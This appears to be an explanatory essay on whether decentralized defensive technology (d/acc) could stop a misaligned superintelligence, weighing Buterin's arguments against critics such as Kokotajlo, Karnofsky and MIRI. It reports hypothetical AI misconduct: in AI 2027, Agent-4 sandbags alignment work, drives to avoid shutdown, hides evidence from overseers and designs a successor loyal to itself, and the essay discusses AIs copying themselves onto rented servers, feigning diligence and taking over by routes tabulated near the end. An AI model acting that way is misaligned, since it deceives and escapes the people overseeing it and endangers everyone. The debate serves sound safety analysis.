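# Whether decentralized defense can protect against misaligned superintelligence

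## What decentralized defense is and why misaligned superintelligence challenges it

Defensive accelerationism, or d/acc, is a proposal to make the world safer by building protective technologies first and spreading them widely, without giving more power to any government, company or other central authority. Vitalik Buterin, a cofounder of the blockchain network Ethereum, introduced it in November 2023. Supporters expect better vaccines, more secure software and more trustworthy public information to protect people from many dangers at once, including advanced AI. Critics from AI safety, the field concerned with preventing harm from AI, agree that these protections would help against a criminal or terrorist who uses AI, but doubt that they would hold against an AI that has its own aims and is far more capable than anyone defending against it.

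### The d/acc programme

Fortune (2023) presented Buterin's essay *My techno-optimism* (2023) as a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, which called for renewed enthusiasm about technology and markets. Buterin shared the enthusiasm but argued that the direction of progress matters as well as its size. He held that some technologies improve the world much more reliably than others, and that the pursuit of profit alone will not select for them.

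The name "d/acc" plays on "e/acc", or effective accelerationism, a movement that wants to speed up technological progress in general. At first the "d" could stand for defense, decentralization, democracy or differential. Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, combined them as "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". "Differential" means speeding up some technologies relative to others. The idea comes from earlier writing on differential technology development in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.

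Buterin explained the formula by describing what happens when each part is missing. People who spread technology without caring about defense leave the world exposed to catastrophe, or to a strongman who offers protection and then never gives up power. People who build defenses under central control forget that the danger often comes from the center. His example was the World Health Organization, which for years did not acknowledge that Covid is airborne. He thought slowing technology down gives up enormous benefits and rewards whoever cheats, though he allowed that it can work for a while, as nuclear non-proliferation has so far.

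The offense–defense balance is how hard it is to attack compared with how hard it is to defend. A technology or a whole world is "defense-favoring" when defending is easier. In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin uses "attack" to mean anything that goes against other people's interests and that they feel a need to react to, including both scams and invasions. His standard example of a defense-favoring place is Switzerland, where mountains helped the country survive while leaving most power with its cantons and voters. His contrasting example is the open Eurasian steppe. Where defense is hard, he expects a period of war and then rule by the strongest, so he treats defense and decentralization as one programme.

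Sorting technologies this way is difficult. Nielsen (2023) pointed out in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* that many countries with nuclear weapons describe them as defensive. Buterin had already conceded that the boundaries are unclear, but he did not think this invalidated the principle.

Buterin divided defense into four fields. Physical defense includes missile shields, but he put more weight on infrastructure that keeps working when supply chains break, such as the Starlink satellite service that helped Ukraine stay connected during the war. Biological defense includes air filtering in buildings, which slows the spread of airborne germs, including ones that nobody has identified yet. The other two fields deal with information and differ in how easily people can agree on who the attacker is. Cyber defense covers clear cases, such as a thief breaking into a digital wallet,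 and its tools include GrapheneOS, a phone operating system designed to resist intrusion. Information defense deals with things like misleading political posts, where agreement is much harder. His main example is Community Notes, a feature of the social network X that attaches corrections to posts when users from across the political spectrum approve them.

Much of this work is hardening, which means making people, software, buildings and institutions harder to attack, whoever the attacker is. An air filter works equally well whether a virus came from a farm, a laboratory accident or a terrorist. Hardening fits well with Buterin's aim of protection that does not assume "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge". If hardening also worked against a hostile AI, nobody would need to know in advance which AIs were hostile.

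### Misuse and misalignment

Superintelligence is AI that far outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. A misaligned AI pursues goals that its makers and users did not intend and would reject. Misuse is harm done by people who use AI as a tool.

Suppose a criminal gang uses an AI model to find a flaw in a hospital's network, locks the patient records and demands a ransom. This is misuse, because the AI does what the gang asks. The gang wants money, fears prison and depends on a model that the provider can withdraw, and the hospital or the police can use each of these against it.

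Now suppose that an AI breaks into the same hospital without anyone instructing it to, because it could use the hospital's computers to run extra copies of itself where its developer cannot see them. The damage on the first morning might look identical. But there is no gang to arrest, paying a ransom would not stop the AI, and copies may already be running elsewhere. If the hospital's security software uses the same AI model, it may even share the attacking AI's goal.

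If the hospital had fixed the flaw beforehand, neither break-in could have happened that way. Defenders of d/acc rely a good deal on this point. Their critics ask how many other flaws there are, and whether a superintelligence would find one that no human had noticed.

Buterin does not deny that the two dangers differ. In a 2024 podcast interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours, he said the big question is whether AI is another invention like the printing press or more like a new species that displaces a weaker one. He put the chance of a terrible outcome from AI, such as human extinction, at about 8 or 9%.

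### Too little time, or too strong an adversary

After discussing the four fields in the founding essay, Buterin wrote that none of this yet addressed superintelligent AI, a gap that critics would later point to. He expected that someone would eventually build an AI that thinks a thousand times faster than people, and that no group of humans using tools by hand could compete with it. He suggested joining human minds and machines ever more closely.

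One objection is that these defenses may not be ready in time. In January 2025 Buterin called this the most compelling argument against his essay that he had heard, and he credited it to the AI safety community. According to this argument, the world could build all of these defenses if it had half a century to prepare. But artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people, may be three years away, and superintelligence may follow three years later. Filters and secure software would then arrive too late, so speeding up beneficial technology would not be enough. Governments would also have to slow down dangerous technology, with rules strong enough to upset powerful people.

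Buterin admitted that in 2023 he had offered no specific strategy for this, beyond vague appeals not to build risky forms of superintelligence. Although he had built his programme around acceleration, he now proposed legal liability for harm and, if that proved too weak, a "soft pause". This would be a standby ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one to two years. He described both measures as stopgaps until there was something more stable, of which d/acc technologies would be a large part.

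He also asked how an AI would take over the world and matched each route with a field of defense: cyber defense if it hacks computers, biological defense if it creates a plague, and information defense if it persuades people to trust it or to distrust one another.

The other objection is that a superintelligence might choose a route that is not on that list, or take a familiar one in a way that nobody has guarded against. The AI researcher Abram Demski argued in the discussion beneath Kokotajlo's *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025) that whatever method such an AI chose would probably be better than any specific plan people could come up with. Demski added that by then the defensive technologies would come from AIs, which could withhold them or build them badly.

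More years would largely answer the objection about time. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, one of Buterin's main opponents in the dispute, agreed that longer timelines leave more room for defensive technology. Extra years would help much less against an adversary that outthinks every defender, unless the defenders also became more capable. But the argument that a superior mind would find some way to win is hard to test, because someone can still make it whatever defense is proposed, and it is more useful when someone explains how that mind would win.

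### The race ending of AI 2027

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, the writer Scott Alexander and others published AI 2027, a month-by-month scenario of the arrival of superintelligence. They compared guessing the strategy of such an AI to predicting the moves of a much better chess player, but chose to be concrete anyway. The scenario has two endings, and everyone dies in the one called "race".

A fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses AI to speed up its own AI research. In September 2027 it has Agent-4, which is better at that research than any human, and runs 300,000 copies at about fifty times human thinking speed. Agent-4 is misaligned because its training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks and, outside a narrow range of checkable questions, could not distinguish honest answers from answers that only looked honest. It ends up with drives to continue its research, gain influence and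 avoid being shut down, and with almost no concern for what people want.

OpenBrain more or less catches it. An older model, Agent-3, finds that copies of Agent-4 do better on some alignment tasks when researchers add random noise to the copies, which suggests they had been using part of their ability for sabotage. Probes also detect thoughts of deception and takeover inside Agent-4. None of this is proof, and a Chinese rival, DeepCent, is only two months behind. A committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.

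Agent-4 then designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests. Agent-5 gains power mostly by being useful. It gives officials excellent advice, keeps alarming evidence from the committee, and lobbies better than any person could. In "AI 2027", the last month in which humans have a plausible chance of controlling their future comes at the end of 2027. During 2028, OpenBrain releases Agent-5 to the public, and the American military uses it in weapons programmes for fear of China. Chinese AIs urge Beijing to do the same. By the end of that year, new robot factories produce a million robots a month.

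DeepCent's AI is also misaligned, and it makes a deal with Agent-5 at humanity's expense. In 2029 the two governments agree to end their arms race by replacing both systems with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1. It is supposed to want both nations to flourish, but its goals actually reflect the deal between the two AIs. Consensus-1 has no rival, and it waits until mid-2030, when people have become an obstacle to its expansion, to release a dozen quietly spreading biological weapons in major cities. It then triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the few survivors.

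The story also includes a threat of misuse, which people contain. In July 2027 outside testers find that a cheaper model, Agent-3-mini, can give amateurs highly effective instructions for making a bioweapon. The company keeps the model on its own servers, where it resists attempts to get around its safeguards, and no terrorist attack follows. The public later remembers the bioweapon warnings as false alarms and takes new warnings less seriously.

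AI 2027 places the killing about two and a half years after people lose control. Its summary stresses that humans willingly hand over autonomy to AIs that seem aligned, until the AIs have enough physical power to do without humans. Better air filters in 2030 would therefore matter only if someone independent of Consensus-1 were left to build and run them, and much of the later argument is about whether anyone would be.

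AI 2027 is one tentative scenario. Its main page says that the goal is predictive accuracy and that none of it is a recommendation. In its "slowdown" ending, which starts from the same committee vote, humans stay in control. Kokotajlo has since said that he and his coauthors did not expect events to move quite so fast.

### How the dispute developed

Buterin published *My techno-optimism* on 27 November 2023. Three days later, Nielsen called d/acc a good start but not nearly sufficient, because some technologies might be so destructive and so easy to make that only ignorance of them would keep people safe. Buterin responded to the objection about short timelines on 5 January 2025. AI 2027 came out that April, and on 10 July Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, objected that defenders would gain new powers too. Kokotajlo reposted the reply the next day with his own objections, which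 led to a long discussion. In 2026 the debate turned to scenarios with several leading AIs. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) gave OpenBrain two competitors only a month behind it, because several companies seemed to be competing for the lead at the start of that year. In May, Buterin, Dew and Pande (2026), in *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era*, discussed "sanctuary technology", systems that provide safety and coordination without taking away people's freedom.

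Critics argue that defenses that work against human attackers may fail against a superintelligence. Buterin's most direct answer is that a sufficiently hardened world could resist a takeover. Other answers are to keep AI a tool that people steer, have many AIs check one another, or hold a pause on computing power in reserve. Kokotajlo and others would focus mainly on the leading AI, by slowing its development or making sure it is aligned. Which approach seems sensible depends heavily on how fast AI advances and how large a lead one developer can get. It also depends on whether people could lose control without any attack, by relying on AI more and more. Two practical considerations are how well people have built the defenses so far and how much time hardening could gain.

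## Why defenses against human attackers may fail against a superintelligence

Most security measures leave an attack possible but make it so hard and risky that few people who want to attack are able to, and most of those who are able decide against it. These measures work because human attackers have weaknesses that defenders can count on. Critics of d/acc argue that a superintelligence would lack most of these weaknesses and would also find attacks that nobody had thought to defend against.

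### The weaknesses of human attackers

A gang that locks a hospital's patient records for ransom needs someone who can find a flaw in the network, but people with that skill are scarce and can earn a good living legally. The gang has little money, so it avoids well-protected hospitals and looks for easier victims. Its members fear prison and have to trust one another, although any of them could inform on the rest or run off with the ransom. They also make mistakes, such as reusing a password that the police can trace to them.

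Many defenses depend on weaknesses of human attackers that defenders seldom write down. Laboratories that store dangerous viruses can get by with imperfect checks on their staff partly because very few people have both the skill and the desire to start a pandemic. A company can leave some flaws in its software because the few people who could find them spend their time on other things.

### Hundreds of millions of copies

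Holden Karnofsky, who cofounded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and later joined the AI company Anthropic, argued in 2022 that AIs could overpower humanity even if they were no smarter than people. His Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* starts from the fact that training an AI model takes far more computing power than running it.

Karnofsky supposed that training the first AI with human-level abilities would take 10^30 arithmetic operations, and that running one copy would take 10^14 operations per second. The computation used for training would then be enough to run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years. Once training ended, the developer could use the same amount of computing power to run about 300 million copies for a year. That is over a hundred times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves, and around 6% of the world's working-age population.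 The copies could then earn money and rent more computers. Karnofsky adapted his figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra and assumed that such an AI would arrive around 2036.

Newer estimates suggest that Karnofsky had the scale about right. An October 2026 report in *Economic impact of AI*, a collection from Epoch AI, which tracks AI trends, estimates that the world's chips, with the memory shipped through 2027, could run 33–171 million agents at once if they used the most advanced models, or billions if they used efficient open ones. But these chips belong to many owners, whereas Karnofsky imagined a single developer with that many copies. Epoch AI also found that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, so a fixed budget pays for many more copies each year.

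The copies might also think faster than people. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that at the end of 2027 a leading company will run about a million superintelligent copies at fifty times human thinking speed, using only 6% of its computing power. In a year they would do as much thinking as 50 million people who never slept. In an essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also asked readers to imagine 50 million people, all much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appearing somewhere in the world around 2027, and called this a dangerous situation.

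*The Problem*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), compares a superintelligence to at least a small nation of brilliant scientists working around the clock at ten thousand times human speed. MIRI is a nonprofit that has worked on AI alignment for two decades. These scientists would do about two hundred years of work every week. MIRI calls this a minimum because a superintelligence might also think in better ways than any scientist.

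### Which weaknesses an AI would share

An AI with this many copies would have no shortage of experts. Training a human specialist takes decades, but once one copy of the AI can find flaws in hospital software, all of them can. A lack of money would not hold it back for long either. Karnofsky expected AIs to earn money by trading on financial markets or inventing things. He expected them to rent servers through human helpers or by posing as ordinary customers, who rarely have to show up in person.

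Threats of punishment would work differently against an AI than against a human attacker. Nobody can imprison an AI, and deleting one copy leaves the others running. But MIRI points out that an AI can pursue almost any goal better if it keeps running, so it would treat being shut down as an obstacle. That gives it a reason to avoid attacks that would probably fail and expose it. Buterin relies on this when he argues that a high chance of even partial failure would strongly deter an AI that already holds a powerful position.

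It is less clear whether AIs would coordinate with one another. Copies of one model might all have the same goal, and then none of them would have a reason to inform on the others. But Karnofsky's 2022 argument assumed that AIs would work together against humanity and left explaining why for later. In the 2025 80,000 Hours interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he guessed that many of the AIs' obstacles would be in coordinating with one another, especially between AIs at different companies. He still thought people would be in serious trouble if almost all the AIs were trying to take over, even for different reasons.

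AIs, particularly the early ones, would also make mistakes. MIRI says that the first AIs to plot against the people testing them are fairly bad at it, and worries that observers will conclude too soon that such plotting is harmless. Having many copies could also make an AI easier to catch. If one copy has a telltale habit, the others probably do too, so investigators who learn to recognize it in one can look for it in the rest.

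Unlike a human gang, an AI starts without a body or property, and it runs on computers that somebody else can switch off. Karnofsky accepted that this would make a takeover harder but took little comfort from it. He asked readers to imagine a huge population of highly skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilization using only the internet. They could recruit allies on Earth with money, threats or promises of good treatment later. The allies could legally buy land and servers, which would then look like ordinary human property. Or the AIs could pretend to be working hard for the company that ran them while using its computers for their own plans.

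Karnofsky did not think that running only a few AIs would solve the problem. He argued that as long as anyone can rent large amounts of computing power, one AI that breaks into enough servers to make a few copies of itself could earn money and rent more servers to run more copies.

This comparison weakens the case for some defenses much more than others. Criminal penalties and background checks work by influencing or screening people, so they would lose most of their effect against a superintelligence. Hardening does not depend on who the attacker is, so supporters of d/acc can accept nearly everything Karnofsky wrote about numbers and still favor hardening.

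### Methods that nobody has listed

Defenders have to choose what to harden, and critics doubt that they could know what to protect. In his reply to AI 2027, Buterin went through the AI's possible weapons one by one and argued that a pandemic, hacking and mass persuasion were all much less certain to work than the scenario supposed. This approach is open to Demski's objection that a superintelligence would probably have a better method than any that people could think of. If people blocked every plan they could think of, the AI would use a different one, so showing that a bioweapon would fail is only weak evidence that the AI would fail.

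Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's cofounder and its president, make a similar argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review of the book, quotes their comparison of humanity to a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern army. An officer in 1825 could have prepared for better muskets and bigger cannons, but not for radar-guided missiles, because he did not know that radio waves existed. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to draw on science that people have not yet discovered.

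MIRI, like AI 2027, compares facing a superintelligence to playing chess against a much stronger opponent, where people can be confident of losing without knowing which move will beat them. MIRI thinks the real world is harder to defend because it allows so many more moves. People could foresee a hundred new kinds of attack and still have covered only a small fraction of what is possible.

Kokotajlo argued more cautiously. He agreed that careful preparation could foil any particular strategy, including a bioweapon, if a rival company with a friendly AI built the countermeasures quickly enough. But he worried that the stronger AI would think of something the defenders had missed, or find a way to undermine what they had built. He also admitted that real events would probably be messier than the quick, clean killing in AI 2027, perhaps more like a war, and said that he and his coauthors had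 been under pressure to keep the story short and simple. Still, he thought that if a company and the US government both trusted a deceptive superintelligence, it would have both greater skill and a stronger position than its opponents.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and Demski both treat the list of possible methods as practically endless. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* disputes this and calls the routes to takeover "somewhat definable and consistent". They usually involve exploiting weaknesses in computer systems, manipulating people, or quickly seizing resources and infrastructure. An AI might escape from its developer by a trick that nobody foresaw, but it would still need computers to run on, and people can monitor large collections of computers without knowing the trick in advance. Similarly, air filters stop even unidentified germs.

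This is a good answer for computers and germs. It works less well for manipulation, which covers anything an AI might say to anyone, because there is no equivalent of an air filter for speech. It also depends on an AI's needs staying the same, and the cavalry comparison is meant to show that they won't.

### Ten blocked routes

This example shows how much depends on what the AI knows and whether it can stay hidden. The probabilities are assumed, since nobody has measured them. Suppose there are ten separate routes to takeover, and defenders have a 95% chance of having blocked each one. If the defenses are independent, so that a failure in one makes no other failure more likely, the chance that all ten hold is 0.95^10, or about 60%. That leaves about a 40% chance that at least one route is open.

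An AI that could try every route would therefore succeed 40% of the time. MIRI describes this kind of attacker when it says that a superintelligence could prepare and attempt many approaches at once and would need only one to work. With a hundred routes, the chance that every defense holds drops below 1%. To get back to a 95% chance of blocking all ten routes, defenders would have to block each one with about 99.5% reliability.

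But suppose the first failed attempt exposes the AI, and people then shut it down. If it has to choose a route blindly, it has only a 5% chance of success. An AI that could fail twice and still try a third time would succeed about 14% of the time. The defenses are the same in all these cases, which differ only in how many attempts the AI can make before people stop it.

Knowledge of the defenses can make up for having only one attempt. An AI that could tell which routes were open would succeed 40% of the time on its first try. The other 60% of the time, it would find no opening, do nothing and give no sign that anything was wrong. Imperfect knowledge would also help. If the AI recognized every open route but mistook one blocked route in twenty for an open one, an attempt on a route that looked open would have a 51% chance of success instead of 5%. The AI in Yudkowsky and Soares's story behaves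 much like this. According to The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, it explores many ways of gaining power before it releases a virus that seems mild.

How easily an AI could learn about the defenses depends on the kind of attack. It could secretly study a copy of a hospital's software for as long as it liked and test thousands of attacks on it. But it could not rehearse a worldwide pandemic, or secretly find out how a whole country would respond to a propaganda campaign. Secrecy would help defenders in some places, but advocates of d/acc prefer open designs that everyone can inspect, including attackers. Buterin responds that software developers with good AI tools would find the flaws before release.

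The example also treats each route as a single barrier, when most routes have several stages. Kraus observes that the AI in the book has to hide its misalignment, steal a copy of itself from its developer and get access to biological laboratories, and that people could make each of these harder. If people had an independent 63% chance of stopping it at each of the three stages, they would stop it 95% of the time. Mediocre defenses can therefore combine into a strong one, but they protect much less if they share a flaw, for example because the same AI model monitors all three stages and misses the same things each time.

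Demski in effect adds an eleventh route that nobody has guarded. Suppose there is a 50% chance that such a route exists and the AI finds it. Against an AI that could try everything, perfect defenses on the ten known routes would then keep people safe only 50% of the time, and the 95% defenses would do so 30% of the time. Moving from 30% to 50% would be a large gain, so blocking known routes could be well worth doing even if it proves little about whether people are safe. How much it is worth depends on the chance of an eleventh route, and the two sides' guesses about that chance are very different.

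### Physical limits and slow experiments

A very intelligent AI would still need energy, materials and machines. Kraus makes the general point that intelligence is not the same as power. The cavalry comparison leaves this out, because its modern army already has factories, fuel supplies and trained crews developed over two centuries. A new superintelligence might know how to design such an army, but it would not have one.

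Thinking faster shortens only the thinking part of a project. Suppose that inventing a new weapon would take human researchers ten years, nine spent thinking and one spent waiting for experiments. An AI that thinks ten thousand times faster would get through the nine years of thinking in about eight hours, but it would still have to wait a year for the experiments. The whole project would go only about ten times faster.

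MIRI accepts that thinking faster would not speed up everything a superintelligence does, just as a car that is a hundred times faster does not let anyone do their grocery shopping a hundred times faster. But it expects a superintelligence to find ways to need fewer tests. People who design space probes can't test several designs a day, as Google's programmers can, so they plan carefully and run cheap simulations first. Every experiment would seem slow to a mind that thinks thousands of times faster than a person, so MIRI expects a superintelligence to plan all of its experiments this way. MIRI also expects it to favor tiny machines and engineered microbes, because small things can work and reproduce much faster than large ones.

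According to Kraus, Yudkowsky and Soares give similar reasons. They say a superintelligence would learn more from existing data, design its inventions to work despite remaining uncertainties, and use its first experiments to build faster laboratories. In the weapon example, if careful planning removed nine-tenths of the experiments, the wait would fall from a year to about five weeks. Kraus agrees that the gains could be very large, but doubts that something like a microscopic self-copying factory would be easy to invent, especially for an AI only moderately better than people.

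There is little evidence on how far an AI could cut down its experiments. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* predicted that by 2030 the physical side of scientific research will probably have advanced less than the digital side, and that this would give people strong incentives, and more resources, to speed up the physical side.

Commenting on Kokotajlo's post, AI researcher Tom Davidson argued that these delays could leave room for defense. If both a takeover and the building of new infrastructure take several years, he suggested, defenders whose AI is six months behind might still be in time. But delays do not affect both sides equally, because a virus copies itself while people have to install air filters one building at a time.

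Physical limits also matter less if the AI does not need to invent anything. The AIs in Karnofsky's Cold Takes post can use existing weapons, hired people and robots companies have already built. Karnofsky compared them to people planning a revolution, who mostly wait for a chance to act together rather than make hopeless attacks. In the 2025 interview, he suggested that an AI's best strategy might be to behave perfectly until people had put it in charge of nearly everything.

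The limits probably help defenders most while AIs are roughly as capable as people and do not yet control many machines. In an 80,000 Hours recording, Karnofsky said that if takeover were very hard at that stage, people could get useful work out of the AIs and be better prepared for stronger ones.

### Evidence about unknown methods

Blocking one more route cannot refute Demski's argument, so evidence about it has to come from elsewhere. One possible source is whether AIs find weaknesses that human experts missed after years of searching. This has begun to happen in cryptography, where an AI found a new attack in November 2026, although the attack did not break the encryption standards it was relevant to. That gives the critics some support in fields where an AI can check its own answers on a computer. It is much weaker evidence that an AI could find an unknown way to manipulate a government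 or build a weapon in secret.

At the start of Yudkowsky and Soares's story, their fictional AI, Sable, can solve the Riemann hypothesis, then perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Kraus thought it implausible that a company with such an AI would do no real safety testing, or that nobody would suspect an AI when a terrible plague broke out. Mathematicians did prove the Riemann hypothesis with AI in November 2026, and by then developers were testing their models for misaligned behavior. So an AI can be extraordinary at mathematics without having anything like Sable's power. But Sable could also hack, deceive and design viruses, and we can't infer from the proof how soon one AI might do all of these well.

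Gavin Runeblade, a commenter in the discussion of Buterin's reply, suspected that arguments over how an AI would attack are really arguments over how much smarter it would be. This seems at least partly right. If the AI were only somewhat better than the best human experts, the defenders' list of attack methods would probably be close to complete, and slow experiments would hold the AI back considerably. If it were as far ahead of them as a modern army is of cavalry, the list would be much less useful.

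Kokotajlo challenged Buterin to write his own version of AI 2027, running to about 2035, in which the misaligned AIs win the trust of political and business leaders but still cannot take over. Kokotajlo predicted that Buterin would get stuck on timing. For example, the story might need AI tools that help people resist persuasion, but nobody could build them until 2028, and by then the leading AI might already be working against anyone who tried.

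## The case that a hardened world could resist takeover

The most direct argument that defenses could stop a misaligned superintelligence is Buterin's July 2025 reply to AI 2027. For the sake of argument, he accepted the scenario's timeline, its misaligned superintelligence, and nearly everything else in the "race" ending before the attack that kills everyone. But he thought this attack would probably fail, because a world with such powerful AI would also have far better defenses than today's.

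### New powers on both sides

In AI 2027, the leading AI gains what Buterin called "godlike" powers within a few years, while everyone else's economy and defenses stay roughly where they were. He found this inconsistent with the scenario's own timeline. Even in the version where everyone dies, people have cures for cancer and aging by 2029 and can upload a human mind to a computer. He thought it odd that the same people would face a pandemic in 2030 with little more protection than they had in 2025.

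Buterin admitted that nobody could deploy many of his countermeasures within a few years in today's world, because people are slow and governments still run many services on paper. But in the AI 2027 scenario, the strongest AI covers prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels by 2030. He argued that if it can do that, the second-strongest AI can install sensors, lamps and air filters in buildings.

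Kokotajlo saw no contradiction, because he had imagined that during 2028 the leading AIs and their companies would absorb their competitors, partner with them or drive them out of business. The amazing technologies would exist, but OpenBrain's and DeepCent's AIs would have developed almost all of them and be using them for misaligned goals. DeepCent's AI, the second-strongest in the story, takes part in the plot against humanity. So Buterin's comparison works only if some capable AI is still on the side of the people who need the filters.

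In the discussion under Kokotajlo's post, Tom Davidson proposed a test for whether an AI was refusing to build good defenses. OpenBrain's staff could ask an early model for the fifty most promising defensive projects and have human experts draw up their own list. If the experts thought of an excellent project that the model had left out, this would be some evidence of sabotage, and the company could train the model not to do it again.

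Kokotajlo expected an AI to get around Davidson's test by working on plenty of impressive projects and neglecting only those that could stop it. He compared OpenBrain's staff to the public today, few of whom treat OpenAI's failure to pioneer rules limiting its own power as proof of bad intentions. Lukas Finnveden, another participant, replied that a whole company that distrusted its AI would have much more leverage over it than a few nonprofits have over OpenAI. Kokotajlo agreed but expected OpenBrain's leaders to trust the AI and only a few junior employees to worry. The test also can't catch an AI that leaves out ideas too advanced for the experts to think of.

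### Takeover routes and their defenses

The table below covers the weapons Buterin discussed and two routes he left out: theft of computing power and capture of the AI company.

| Route | Main defenses | What they have to achieve | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | Clean indoor air, fast testing, stronger immunity | Each infected person infects fewer than one other on average | Agents that do not spread from person to person |
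| Hacking | Software and hardware that developers check thoroughly before release | Attackers cannot control the systems that keep people alive | Old equipment, and flaws that many systems share |
| Persuasion | Personal AIs that check messages, and many separate sources of information | Enough people stay willing to defend themselves | Good advice that wins an AI trust and power |
| Drones and robots | Local control of police, armed forces and anti-drone defenses | No single AI commands most of the world's weapons | An enemy with far more factories |
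| Theft of computing power | Secure data centers, with inspections | People find and stop unauthorized copies | Owners who run the AI willingly |
| Capture of the AI company | Monitoring inside the company and scrutiny from outside | People detect misalignment before the AI designs its successor | An AI that passes every test |

### An 18-fold cut in the spread of disease

Buterin began with biology because AI 2027 ends with biological weapons. He wanted filters, ventilation and germ-killing ultraviolet light to clean shared air. With sensors, people would learn within hours that they were infected. Other sensors would analyze genetic material in the environment to detect new viruses, which PCR tests cannot do because they detect only known sequences. He also hoped for treatments that strengthen the immune system against many diseases at once.

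He guessed that cleaner air would cut transmission 4-fold, that early detection would cut it another 3-fold by getting infected people to quarantine at once, and that even a crude boost to immunity in the airways would cut it by a further factor of 1.5. Together that is 4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18, near the top of his overall range of 10 to 20. He thought this would stop every existing airborne disease from spreading, even measles, and that better technology could go much further.

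Measles is a demanding test because, by the usual textbook estimates, one case infects 12 to 18 other people when nobody is immune. An 18-fold cut would reduce this to between 0.67 and 1. If each case would otherwise infect 15 people, it would instead infect 0.83, so each round of infections would be smaller than the last. An outbreak that began with a hundred cases would end after about 600 in total. A 10-fold cut, at the bottom of Buterin's range, would not be enough, because each case would still infect at least 1.2 others. Most diseases are much easier to stop. If one case normally infected five people, an 18-fold cut would reduce that to about 0.3.

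Buterin's three factors multiply only if each measure works equally well on the infections that get past the others. This may not be true inside a home, where someone who tests positive and quarantines can still infect their family, and an air filter does little for two people sleeping side by side. If a tenth of all transmission escaped all three measures, the fraction left would be 0.1 + 0.9/18 = 0.15. That is less than a 7-fold cut, and each measles case would infect about 2.25 people instead of 0.83. If each measure missed a tenth of transmission but the gaps were unrelated, the cut would be about 11-fold. Buterin's estimate therefore depends on the measures reaching nearly all people and places, including the hardest to reach.

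Buterin's essay of January 2025 imagines how this might look in daily life. In 2042 a virus appears that simulations rate as perhaps five times worse than Covid would have been twenty years earlier. Most people do nothing special, since clean indoor air already prevents much of the spread. 60% of people put on a mask when a pocket air tester beeps and stay home when they test positive, and the pandemic disappears within two months. The story gives the world seventeen years to prepare, but the attack in AI 2027 comes in 2030. The story also has no enemy, while a superintelligence would know how well the filters worked and could look for something that spreads more easily than measles.

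Early warning might matter more than the exact size of the cut. The attack in AI 2027 works only if nobody notices the infections in time. Buterin thought widespread sequencing would make them very hard to hide, even if the AI used several biological agents that were dangerous only in combination.

The 18-fold figure does not apply to poisons or to germs that don't spread from person to person. Quarantine doesn't help against these, so the factor of 3 disappears, and clean air helps only if the agent is airborne. Buterin named two other threats that his biological argument did not cover, mosquito-sized killer drones and mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of the molecules that natural life uses). He thought that neither could give an AI the sudden, clean victory described in AI 2027, and that it was easier to see how people could defend against them with similar technology.

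Buterin did not promise that people would win such a war, and said it would be extremely dangerous whatever they did. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, was less sure than Buterin about who has the advantage in biology in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026). He recommended much the same defenses, including early detection, fast vaccines and better protective equipment, and pointed out that they would also help against natural pandemics.

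### Three preconditions

A commenter called Viliam argued under Kokotajlo's post that air filters don't help if an AI can switch them off, persuade people not to install them or send drones after those who do. Viliam expected a superintelligence to spend years making such precautions look ridiculous and to list the few people who took them anyway, so that it could attack those people by other means.

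Buterin had anticipated a combined attack, and he said his defenses would work only if three conditions held. Local authorities, whether human or AI, must control physical security, and they must not all be puppets of the leading AI. The leading AI must be unable to hack every country's or city's defenses at once. It must also not control the world's information so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves.

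His argument needs all three conditions to hold. If each had an independent 70% chance of holding, all three would hold only about 34% of the time. They are probably not independent, since an AI that could hack everything could also take control of local police drones. This dependence could raise the chance that all three hold above 34%, but it would also mean that one failure could cause the others to fail.

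Buterin thought local control might or might not prevail. Some countries have a strong national police force and others have many local ones, and AI will probably force all of them to change. Governments might get lazy and all depend on one supplier, such as the data-analysis company Palantir, or they might choose open-source technology that their own people develop. He hoped they would choose well. Defense work has been distributed before. RAND, a research organization, has drawn on civil defense and on preparations for terrorism after September 2001 to argue that individuals, companies, cities and states can all build resilience to AI risks.

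Kokotajlo agreed that the preconditions would be enough to prevent a sudden total victory, but not that they would be enough to win a war. Even if France had a power grid and computer networks that no superintelligence could hack, it would still have to defeat an army of robots and drones from American and Chinese factories, during an industrial boom that had left every other economy far behind. For a country in that position, hardening might only delay defeat.

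Finnveden thought Buterin's answer would be to make sure that no single AI controlled even the American military. Local police could hardly fight the national armed forces, but the government might buy AI for different military units from different companies. Kokotajlo accepted that the United States could do this but expected it not to, because it would slow the country down in its race with China, officials would already believe that OpenBrain's AI was aligned, and that AI would be very good at lobbying. The arrangement would also fail to protect people if the units' AIs all turned out to be misaligned and joined forces.

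### Why software might come to favor defenders

Many security professionals think the best anyone can do is fix flaws quickly as they turn up. Buterin disagreed, though he acknowledged being more optimistic than most experts. If only attackers had superintelligent tools for finding flaws, they would find a great many. But if everyone had such tools, developers would run them on their own code and fix the flaws before releasing it.

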